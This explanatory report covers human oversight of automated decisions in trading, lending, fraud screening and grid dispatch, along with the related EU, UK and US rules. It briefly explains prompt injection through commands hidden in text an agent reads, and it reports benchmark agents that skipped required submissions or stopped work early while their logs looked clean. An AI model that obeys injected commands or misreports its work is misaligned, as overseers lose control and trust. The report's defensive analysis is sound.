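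Both sets of rules are binding, but they let each firm set its own limits. The American rule requires "appropriate" limits, and the broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. A limit of $10 billion would give a small broker little protection, while a very tight one would block many sound orders, the trading equivalent of a false override. The FCA criticized Citigroup for badly set limits, among other failings, and Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in 45 minutes in 2012, a year after the American rule took effect.

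### Watching and stopping

Under RTS 6, both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team must watch its trading in real time. The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. In the SEC's example, the faulty program could send $30 million of orders in those five seconds, before anyone had read the alert. Live monitoring is therefore more useful against slower problems, such as a strategy that keeps losing money while staying within its limits.

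To intervene, staff need a *kill function*, which immediately cancels any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange. ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, advises that a single decision should be enough to do this. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from, so that staff can stop one strategy without stopping the others.

A kill function cancels orders but can't reverse trades. Suppose a firm buys $50 million of shares and plans to sell index futures to protect itself if the market falls. If someone cancels all its orders after the purchase but before the sale, the firm still owns the shares without that protection. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to plan how they will manage the positions left over, and to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market. Each year they must test their systems and controls with twice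 the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months. This test is sensible because a fault or a market fall is likely to produce many orders and alerts just when staff need the controls.

### The Flash Crash

Controls at each firm can't prevent a crash that many firms cause together while staying within their own limits. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 showed that exchanges also need a way to halt trading for everyone.

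At 2:32 that afternoon in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. This account comes from the final report of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures regulator, as quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

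Trading volume is a poor measure of how much investors want to buy. If fast traders buy contracts from the program and resell them to one another within seconds, volume rises and the program sells faster, even though few of the contracts have gone to buyers who will keep them. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of these short-term traders never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the program was trying to sell. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day.

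Stop orders also created a risk of a chain reaction. A *stop order* tells a broker to sell once the price falls to a certain level, and each such sale can push the price down to the next stop. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) detected that waiting stop orders would move the E-mini by more than the limit of 6 index points, and it paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still add, change or cancel orders during the pause. An auction then set a new starting price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

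The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes a trader who kept selling after the pause, until about 2:51, even as the price recovered. Buyers had returned, and CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving them time to place orders. FIA, a futures industry association, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, though the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before. The timing fits CME's explanation, but one event can't show whether the price would have recovered without a pause. A five-second pause also suits programs better than people. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but could be too short if major news were moving the market.

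Individual shares had no comparable protection across all exchanges. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, and some securities sold for a penny. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. Critics argued that this sent sell orders to places with even fewer buyers, but others thought the slowdown had helped. Regulators concluded that a pause in trading a share should apply on every exchange at once.

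### Halts in today's markets

The "limit up, limit down" (LULD) Plan sets price bands for individual American shares. The SEC approved it as a pilot in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019. Each band is centred on the share's average price over the last five minutes. For shares above $3, the band is normally 5% on either side for large companies and 10% for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and the large companies' bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

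Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $40 over the last five minutes, which puts the lower limit at $38. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $38, the share enters a "limit state". Trading in the share then stops everywhere for five minutes unless, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares on offer at that price or the sellers withdraw them.

| Mechanism | What triggers it | What happens |
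|---|---|---|
| CME's pause for the E-mini in 2010 | Waiting stop orders would move the price more than 6 points | No trades for 5 seconds |
| Band for a large company's shares | Offers or bids stay at the limit for 15 seconds | No trades in the share for 5 minutes; the exchange can add 5 more |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous close before 3:25 p.m. | No share trading for 15 minutes |
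| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 20% | No share trading for the rest of the day |

The market-wide figures also appear in Webull's *Circuit Breaker*, a broker's guide for its customers. A five-minute or fifteen-minute halt gives people time to find out whether the fall reflects real news, raise money, correct a faulty program or decide to buy. The band limits only the speed of a fall. Because the average moves with the price, a share can lose half its value over a day without a pause.

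Halts also have drawbacks. An investor with good reason to sell can't do so, and traders who see a halt coming may rush to sell before it starts. A staff study published by the SEC found many pauses in smaller companies' shares, a large percentage of them at the start of the day, when prices are often unsettled. The *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to change the bands, but the exchanges that run the LULD Plan wrote that assessment.

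American exchanges are now extending trading into the night, when there are fewer buyers and sellers. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets overnight price bands of roughly 20%, which the exchanges expect to introduce on 6 December 2026. Software will reject trades outside the band but will not pause trading automatically. The exchange that lists the share must decide whether to halt it, and a halt will last for the rest of the night session. This gives a person more responsibility than during the day. It may work if someone with the authority to halt trading is awake and has the information, which the daytime rule does not require.

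### A loan application and a suspicious payment

A lender's software typically uses an applicant's credit score and application form to estimate the chance that they won't repay. The lender might approve applicants below 3%, refuse those above 10%, and send the rest to an underwriter, a member of staff who assesses loans. Chow's rule produces the same band of uncertain cases.

Suppose the applicant is a self-employed builder whose bank account shows three months of low income. The software estimates a risk of 8%. The underwriter asks for a tax return and sees that customers pay the builder in a few large sums each year. The underwriter now has a real chance of improving on the score, a much better one than if they had seen only the score and the same three months of payments.

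Lenders struggle to measure how well this works because they don't find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. If an underwriter wrongly confirms a refusal, the lender may never discover the mistake, since there are no payments to track and the applicant may not complain. A lender could approve a small random sample of the borderline applicants it would otherwise refuse and see how many repay, but it would lose money on some of those loans.

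Some fraud decisions must be made quickly, while others can take longer. Suppose a customer tries to send £9,000 to an account she has never paid before, and the software gives the payment a high risk score. The bank holds the payment while an analyst phones her. Since October 2024, British law has let banks delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Fraudsters often coach their victims to reassure the bank, so the analyst may release a payment that the software correctly flagged.

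An instant payment in euros has to arrive within ten seconds. No analyst can phone the customer in that time, so the software must approve or refuse the payment. Refusing is often the safer default for a large, unusual payment, because the customer can still speak to somebody and try again, while the bank may never recover money that has reached a fraudster. However, it would be a nuisance if the software refused every tenth customer.

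### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Where a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

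Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a lender cannot avoid Article 22 by having a clerk confirm each refusal as a formality. The clerk must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If the clerk routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated. The guidelines are the authorities' shared interpretation of the law and are not law themselves.

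The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the company only outlined its method, treating the details as trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

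The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. If only the lender's step counted, the applicant would have no recourse, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would say that it had decided nothing. The court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so it applies even if the applicant doesn't invoke it.

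The judgment makes it harder to satisfy the law just by adding a person at the end of the process. The builder's underwriter has real authority and separate evidence, so the score probably doesn't determine the outcome. If the underwriter refused nearly everyone with a low score, SCHUFA's calculation could count as the decision even if a person signed each refusal. The court did not say how heavily a lender can rely on a score before the score counts as the decision.

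A lender can't tell whether its underwriters catch the software's mistakes by counting how often they disagree with it. If they overturn two of 200 recommended refusals, they may have read every file carefully and found the only two mistakes, or they may have missed 18 of 20. A better test would be to have other underwriters decide a sample of the same files without seeing the scores, then compare the decisions. Large differences would suggest that the scores were influencing people, but would not show which decisions were right.

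In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian phone company that had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the scoring company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The EU AI Act classes most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk.

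Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that let firms make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes credit scoring. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, but ministers can do so in regulations.

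The practical difference for the builder is fairly small. An EU lender has to show that one of the exceptions covers an automatic refusal, and a British lender usually doesn't, but the builder can ask for a human reviewer in either place. In the United States, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific main reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act but has no general right to a human reviewer.

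### What supervisors expect of AI agents

Software agents based on language models can do more than score an application. They might collect the builder's documents, write to the builder and update the bank's records. Financial supervisors have so far mostly applied existing rules to these agents and added advice.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, defines AI agents as systems that can complete tasks autonomously on a user's behalf. The risks it lists include agents acting without human approval or exceeding the user's authority. Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a series of automated steps can be difficult to reconstruct, which makes it harder to supervise an agent or investigate a mistake.

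The report's wording on agents is mild: brokers "may want to consider" steps such as deciding where to put a human in the loop, recording what agents do and restricting their actions (DLA Piper, 2025). For generative AI in general, Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes more specific practices, such as logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version was used, and having people check regularly for errors and bias.

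A broker can't safely ignore these suggestions, even though they aren't new rules. FINRA's existing rules on supervision, communications and record-keeping are binding and still apply when a firm uses AI (Young 2026, *AI In The Crosshairs*). FINRA's examiners will also look at how firms manage AI in practice, according to GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk*. A broker may reject a particular suggestion, but it will then need another way to show that it supervises the agent properly.

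FINRA's technology chief, Steve Randich, told a conference that firms' obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He said that firms need people who are accountable for AI and look at its results, and that this will matter more as agents spread. The SEC published its examination priorities in October 2026, and National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* reports that examiners will check whether firms' use of AI fits their existing duties and matches what they have told investors.

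Banks have a longer tradition of *model risk management*, which means controlling the harm that a wrong or misused model can do. American bank regulators set the pattern in 2011 with guidance that calls for "effective challenge". This means that informed people who did not build a model look for its weaknesses and have enough influence to get them fixed. Similar principles from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, took effect in May 2024. They set out supervisory expectations that banks list their models, rank them by risk and have independent staff validate them. The principles apply to banks with permission to calculate capital requirements using their own models.

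The FCA said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies instead on existing binding rules, including a duty on firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers and a regime that makes named senior managers accountable for parts of the business. Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines in November 2025 that explicitly cover AI agents. Firms would be expected to keep an inventory of their AI, assess how much harm each use could do, and match human oversight and testing to that risk. Such guidelines are not law in Singapore, but the authority considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm.

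An agent is harder to validate than a credit-scoring model. Staff can run a scoring model on 100,000 old applications and compare its estimates with what happened. An agent's next step depends on what it has just read and which systems it can use, so testing it on old applications covers only part of what it may do. Its supplier may also change the underlying model. RTS 6 requires trading firms to record who made and who approved each material change to their algorithmic trading software, and it keeps them fully responsible for software they buy. A bank could keep the same records for a lending agent, and accept the same responsibility for it, without waiting for a new rule.

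Trading controls work well for agents that trade, because a price or exposure limit applies to an order whatever program sent it. Most other actions have no established limits. An agent that changes customers' addresses or emails them about their loans could make thousands of mistakes without exceeding any credit limit. Banks could limit these actions too, for example by allowing an agent 20 address changes an hour and requiring a person to approve any payment to a new account.

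## What rules bind the machine agents, and who answers for them?

A bank that lets its agent make at most 20 address changes an hour has limited one kind of mistake. It must also decide which records the agent may read, when the agent must ask a person, and what happens to half-finished work if someone switches the agent off. Grid companies face the same decisions, often with less time to correct a mistake.

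### Six rules for one order

The city in the dispatch example needs 300 megawatts. Plant A, far away, supplies 250 over two lines, and plant B, in the city, supplies 50. One line fails. The other now carries all 250 megawatts, which it can do for 15 minutes before its load must come down to 200. A machine agent built on a language model detects the failure and proposes lowering A's output by 50 megawatts and raising B's by 50. If B can raise its output by 10 megawatts a minute, the change takes five minutes and has to start by minute 10.

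An agent like this needs six kinds of rule. The details in the table are invented.

| Rule | In this example | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions and data | The agent may read power flows, run simulations and propose changes in output, but may not open circuit breakers or change relay settings | The agent's account has no access to breakers or relays |
| Operating limits | A proposal may move at most 60 MW and must leave every line within its limit | Conventional power-flow software recalculates the result and rejects proposals that fail |
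| Duty to escalate | A dispatcher must approve any change to a real plant, and the agent must report data that look wrong | The dispatch system refuses orders without an approval; a separate program checks how old the data are |
| Separate logged identity | The log shows which agent proposed the order and which dispatcher approved it | The agent has its own account and can't edit the log |
| Fallback | If nobody has answered by minute 9, the conventional dispatch program takes over | A timer that runs outside the agent |
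| Stop command | The dispatcher can halt the agent at any moment | The stop button cancels the agent's access |

The agent sends its proposal at minute 1. Its account allows this, so the proposal goes to the power-flow software, which calculates that the surviving line would carry 200 megawatts and B would produce 100. Both figures are within limits. The dispatcher now has eight minutes to approve or refuse, and the log records the answer under the dispatcher's name. If the agent used the dispatcher's account, an investigator might not be able to tell which of them had ordered the change.

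If nobody answers and the conventional program starts the change at minute 9, it finishes at minute 14, one minute before the deadline.

When a dispatcher stops the agent, an approved order may still be in progress. Suppose the dispatcher approves the order at minute 4, notices the agent making strange proposals elsewhere on the grid, and presses the stop button at minute 6. B has risen by 20 megawatts, so the line still carries 230. If the stop command also froze the two plants, the line would still be overloaded when its 15 minutes ran out. The command should therefore cut off the agent but let the approved order finish, or hand the order to the conventional program. Engineers have to decide this in advance for every action that takes time to complete.

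### Instructions and enforcement

A developer could write all six rules as instructions in the text that the language model receives with each task, but the model may not follow them. It may misread an instruction, lose track of it during a long task, or come across other text that contradicts it. Attackers can exploit this by hiding commands in something the agent reads, such as the free-text notes on an outage request. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

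Permissions and independent checks work even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. If the agent's account can't reach the relays, an attempt to change a relay setting fails, whether it results from a misunderstanding or an attack.

The French grid operator, RTE, is working on permissions of this kind. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes an interface that gives agents 34 tools for running grid simulations, such as loading a network or testing what happens if each line fails in turn. Picault and Goubet propose matching the tools to the user's role. For example, planners could alter the structure of the simulated network, but staff in grid operations could not. Critical actions would need an expert's approval. The interface can also write out a study as a script, so another engineer can repeat it without the agent.

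In early tests, agents have completed a multi-step study on full-size French networks, but RTE has not yet published error rates. The interface filters and condenses long results before they reach the language model, so an engineer who reads only the agent's summary relies on both the filter and the model. The full results remain available.

Enforcement has gaps too. An agent allowed to propose changes in output can propose a bad one, and the power-flow check will pass it if a broken meter feeds the same false reading to both programs. A rule such as "ask a person when you are unsure" is especially hard to enforce, because the agent may give no sign of being unsure. Engineers can add outside triggers for human review, such as old data, conflicting readings from two meters or a simulation that finds no solution, but these cover only the kinds of problems somebody anticipated.

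It therefore helps to have a last layer of protection that involves no AI. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC on using conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. The relay that disconnects an overloaded line, for example, protects the line from a bad order, though the city may lose power as a result.

### Do agents keep to their rules?

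*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on a common engineering task, finding the pairs of failures that would overload a grid most severely. The small test network had 46 lines and other connections that could fail, giving 1,035 possible pairs. Each agent could simulate up to 80 pairs, with the help of two quick screening tools, and then submitted a list of 20. A hidden program that had simulated every pair scored the list. It gave credit only for pairs the agent had simulated itself, because an engineer should not call a grid safe or unsafe without a calculation to support it.

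Software enforced the test's limit of 80 simulations, so no model could exceed it. The instruction to submit a list was not enforced, and one model, Command-R, followed it in only one of eight runs. Command-R had found 13% of the 20 worst pairs on average but received credit for 2%. Another model, Mistral-Nemo, always submitted a list but stopped after an average of 28 simulations.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed the procedure perfectly. It used all 80 simulations without repeating any, always submitted a list, and listed only pairs it had simulated. But it found only 30% of the 20 worst pairs on average, and its results varied widely between runs. A simple script that simulated the pairs of lines already carrying the most power found 52%. Qwen3.5 also followed the procedure perfectly but found 8%, about the same as choosing pairs at random.

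| Method | Share of the procedure's 80 simulations used | Runs with a submitted list | Share of the 20 worst pairs found and reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script: most heavily loaded lines | 100% | All | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | All | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 100% | All | 8% |
| Command-R | 24% | 1 in 8 | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 35% | All | 1% |
| Random choice | 100% | All | 8% |

So a clean log is weak evidence that an agent's answer is right. An engineer checking GPT-5.5's work would find 20 properly simulated pairs and no sign of the 14 or so worst cases missing from the list. GPT-5.5 did better on the single worst case, as the most severe pair it simulated was on average 96% as severe as the true worst.

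These scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now, since all four models are older than today's best. The test also used eight variants of one network and a simplified calculation that ignores voltage. The agents could change plant output to reduce the overloads, but none of the language models tried, so the test shows little about how they would use control over plants.

More capable agents can do more damage when a rule fails. Suppose a grid company tests an agent on a simulated copy of its grid and tells it that everything it can reach is simulated. A configuration mistake then connects the agent to the live grid. Unless the agent notices signs that the grid is real and acts on them, it may treat real power plants as part of the exercise.

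In this case, the configuration mistake removes the enforced barrier, so only the agent's judgement is left to prevent harm. Separate accounts for the simulated and live systems would reduce this risk, provided the simulation account can't send orders to a real plant.

### When many companies use agents

Even if every agent keeps to its own rules, their combined effect can be harmful. In the RAND simulations prompted by this concern, wider use of AI lowered the grid's overall performance. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) adapted an existing model of a grid with two kinds of player. Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators choose how much to take on behalf of consumers. Each player pursues its own payoff, but all incur a penalty if total supply and demand differ.

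At each step the model picks one player at random to make a new choice. The probability that the player chooses option *a* is

Pr(*a*) = e^(*Tu*(*a*)) / Σ e^(*Tu*(*b*))

where *u*(*a*) is the player's payoff from that option, the sum covers every option *b* open to the player, and *T* sets how strongly the player favours the best one. If *T* is 1, an option worth 5 units less than the best is about 0.7% as likely to be chosen. Players therefore usually choose well but occasionally make a bad mistake.

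Tapia and colleagues assumed that a player with AI can consider every possible level of output or demand, while a player without it considers only levels close to the current one. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps at each level of adoption, from one AI user of each kind to twelve of each.

With few AI users, the players' combined welfare rose steadily to near its maximum of about zero on the model's scale. With more AI users, it rose faster, but in more of the simulations it later fell towards about −4.5 million. None of the baseline simulations that settled at that level recovered.

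The cause was the size of the mistakes. A player with the full range of options can make a huge change in one step, and the next player may be unable to compensate. Players limited to small changes make small mistakes, which others can correct. When the researchers restricted the AI users to nearby options as well, the simulations settled at about −970,000, which was much better than −4.5 million but worse than the roughly −15,000 with only a few AI users.

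Nothing in the model is specific to AI, however, so a human player with the same wide range of options would cause the same trouble. The researchers also tested three other advantages AI might bring: more frequent decisions, fewer lost connections and a stronger tendency to pick the best option. None caused the decline. But they tested the advantages one at a time, so they did not find out what happens when players have a wide range of options and also choose better, which is presumably what a company buying AI would want.

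The results also call for caution because the team could not fully reproduce those of the model it started from, and the simulation has no overloaded lines or cascading failures. RAND published the study as a working paper, and the team calls its findings suggestive. The findings support limiting how far one order can move the system, as the 60-megawatt cap does in the example. Tapia and colleagues also recommend human oversight, but the simulation contains no reviewers, so it can't show whether oversight would help.

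### Official advice for infrastructure

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as systems that open valves or circuit breakers. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, led the work.

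Their firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. One reason is that a language model can produce a plausible but false answer. Another is that developers usually build some randomness into its output, so a model that passes a test may answer the same question differently the next time.

Relieving an overloaded line is arguably a safety decision, because a mistake could damage equipment or cut off customers. Under this advice, the agent in the example may suggest the change, but the dispatcher or conventional software should decide. If the dispatcher approves every suggestion without checking it, the language model is in effect making that decision, whatever the procedure requires.

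CISA and ASD's ACSC expect companies to use language models mainly on their business networks, with data exported from the control system. Simpler predictive models may run closer to the equipment. The agencies recommend sending data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back into the control system. An agent set up this way could still advise the dispatcher, who would enter the order by hand. This takes longer, but an attacker who gained control of the agent would have no direct route to the plants.

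Companies should also set thresholds for returning to systems without AI, such as a minimum level of AI performance. The agencies let each company choose the numbers. A grid company might switch off its agent if more than two in 100 proposals fail the power-flow check. But it can return to the older system only if it has kept that system running and its staff can still use it. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose manual skills, which is essentially Bainbridge's 1983 argument.

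The agencies write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. They do not specify which humans, but they advise each company to define everyone's role in advance, log the AI's inputs and outputs, and label the AI in the logs so that it can't be confused with an ordinary user or machine.

All of this is voluntary, like NERC's advice that operators should have the final input. NSA (2025), announcing the document, says infrastructure owners are encouraged to follow its recommendations. A company can make some of them binding on its suppliers through contracts. The agencies suggest requiring suppliers to disclose any AI in their products and to report signs that it can give improper advice. They also suggest that the operator control when AI features are on or off.

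### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main rules on human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems and have not yet taken effect. Article 14 covers the design of these systems, and Article 26 covers the organisations that use them, which the Act calls *deployers*.

Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, usually the developer, must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. Stopping safely can be difficult, as the half-finished grid order shows.

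Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision, and Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act allows full automation. Under the Act, some systems should have built-in limits that they cannot override, so instructions alone are not enough for those systems. Only certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, need two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

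The Act also names automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency to rely too much on the output. Awareness may not be enough, since it did not prevent errors in Skitka's cockpit experiment. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and doesn't explicitly require developers to measure that share.

The deployer's duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, include:

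- using the system according to the provider's instructions
- assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitoring the system, and suspending it and informing the provider and the authorities if it appears to present a risk
- keeping the logs under the deployer's control for at least six months
- telling people when a system in one of the Act's listed sensitive uses makes or assists decisions about them

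"Support" could reasonably include enough time to examine each case, but Article 26 sets no limit on how many cases one reviewer handles. The Act treats financial firms as meeting its general monitoring duty if they comply with the EU internal governance rules that already apply to them.

### Which systems the Act reaches

Some AI systems are high-risk under the Act because they are products, or safety parts of products, that already need an outside body's assessment before sale. Others are high-risk because they serve a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure or credit scoring.

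| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Software that detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Demand forecasts; early warnings of outages that are one precaution among several | 2 December 2027 |
| Credit | Scores used to decide on a person's loan or mortgage | Software that values collateral or monitors existing loans | 2 December 2027 |
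| Emergency care | Software that ranks patients in an emergency department without assessing them clinically | Software that only transcribes emergency calls | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices | AI devices that need an outside body's assessment | Devices that don't need one, unless they serve a listed sensitive use | 2 August 2028 |

Most of the grid examples come from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, and the credit and emergency examples from its *Essential Services*. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains the condition for medical devices in *High-risk AI systems*.

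The credit category is broad enough to include a score that a credit agency produces for another company to use, as SCHUFA did. But the Act exempts software that detects financial fraud, and trading algorithms are not on the list. The program that holds a suspicious £9,000 payment would therefore usually fall outside Articles 14 and 26 in the EU, even though a mistake could cost a customer that sum.

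The grid category is narrower. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines require the software to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, which excludes tools that only inform or optimise. The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances, though it acknowledges that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability.

The Commission's examples are also hard to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability. But the Commission lists similar software as not high-risk if it detects anomalies for a human operator to check, on the grounds that it only enriches the operator's decision. A grid company could therefore argue that its tool is exempt from the rules on human oversight because a human checks the output. Exempting the tool would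 be a mistake if operators pay less attention to whatever it doesn't flag.

The final guidelines may be clearer. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) note that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

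### Why the rules are late

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first deadline. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* reports that the amendment left the underlying duties unchanged.

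One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the EU's official standards can presume it complies with the parts of the Act they cover. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of these standards for high-risk systems in October 2026. It covers how a provider manages quality, and the others are still in development.

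Without a standard, a developer has to work out for itself what "effectively overseen" means for a particular system. The delay gives developers time to do this, but it also lets a hospital use an AI device for almost two more years before Article 26 requires it to assign a competent overseer. Medical device law and the GDPR's limits on automated loan refusals still apply.

### Who answers for a mistake

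Suppose a broken meter reports that plant B is producing 50 megawatts when it is producing 20, so the agent proposes a change that is too small. The power-flow software uses the same reading and passes the proposal. The dispatcher approves it, the line later disconnects, and part of the city loses power.

The developer is responsible for how the agent works and for warning the buyer about its limits. Article 16 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires the provider of a high-risk system to ensure that it meets the Act's requirements. The developer would bear much of the blame if it knew that the agent couldn't detect a broken meter and didn't tell the buyer.

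The grid company chose where to use the agent, what access to give it and which checks to run on its proposals. It also decided how many other alarms the dispatcher had to handle at the same time. The company's clearest mistake in this case was using a check that relied on the same meter as the agent.

A company can also take on the developer's duties. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that a deployer can become a provider under Article 25 of the Act, for example by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving a general-purpose system a high-risk use. A grid company that turned an office chatbot into a tool for deciding on emergency shutdowns would probably have to meet Article 14 itself.

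The dispatcher is responsible for using the available time and information properly. Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on the provider and deployer, not on the individual reviewer. A dispatcher may still have to answer to an employer and, in North America, could lose a NERC certificate. But if every screen showed the same false reading, even a careful dispatcher would probably have approved the order.

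The log can help divide responsibility fairly only if, besides the approval, it records what the dispatcher could see, how long the proposal was on the screen and how many other alarms were active. If another meter clearly showed 20 megawatts and the dispatcher had eight quiet minutes to compare the two, the approval was careless. If the dispatcher had 30 seconds and no second meter, the company had assigned a check that nobody could carry out.

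## How often do reviewers catch a wrong machine output in experiments?

A dispatcher with eight quiet minutes and a second meter can catch a false reading but may still approve it. Ordinary records rarely show how often reviewers approve wrong outputs, because nobody knows for certain which outputs were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the same uncertainty will make the Act's requirement on automation bias hard to enforce. In experiments, researchers avoid this problem by choosing cases with known answers, attaching wrong outputs to some of them, and counting how many of those outputs the reviewers correct.

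The best experiments also give the same cases to people who see no machine output. Suppose reviewers correct 40 of 100 wrong outputs. If people working alone get 80 of those 100 cases right, the machine's advice led to 40 fewer correct answers. If they get only 45 right, the cases were hard and the advice did little harm. Many studies lack this comparison. Some compare wrong advice with right advice, or an AI with a human colleague, which measures something narrower.

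### Ability and willingness to object

A reviewer who rejected every output would have a catch rate of 100%. *Signal detection theory*, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how willing the reviewer is to object.

In the simplest version, a number *x* represents how wrong an output looks to the reviewer. For correct outputs, *x* follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For wrong outputs, the curve has the same shape but is centred on *s*, which measures the reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. When *s* is 0, the reviewer can't tell them apart, and when *s* is 3, the two curves barely overlap. The reviewer objects whenever *x* is above a threshold *k*. A lower *k* means the reviewer is more willing to object, which raises both the catch rate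 and the rate of false overrides.

Ability can therefore be calculated from the catch rate *d* and the false override rate *f*:

*s* = *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*)

where *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of the bell curve. The analysts at the hypothetical bank caught 70% of errors and spoiled 2% of correct decisions, so their *s* is 0.52 + 2.05, or about 2.6.

The best threshold depends on how common errors are. As in the referral rule, *p* is the chance that an output is wrong, *L* is the cost of an uncorrected error and *M* is the cost of a false override. The reviewer should object when the expected loss from accepting the output is larger than the expected loss from overruling it. With two bell curves, this works out as objecting when *x* is above

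*k* = *s*/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)*M* / (*pL*)] / *s*.

The threshold rises as errors become rarer, because an odd-looking output is then more likely to be correct. The table applies the formula to the bank's analysts, holding their ability constant.

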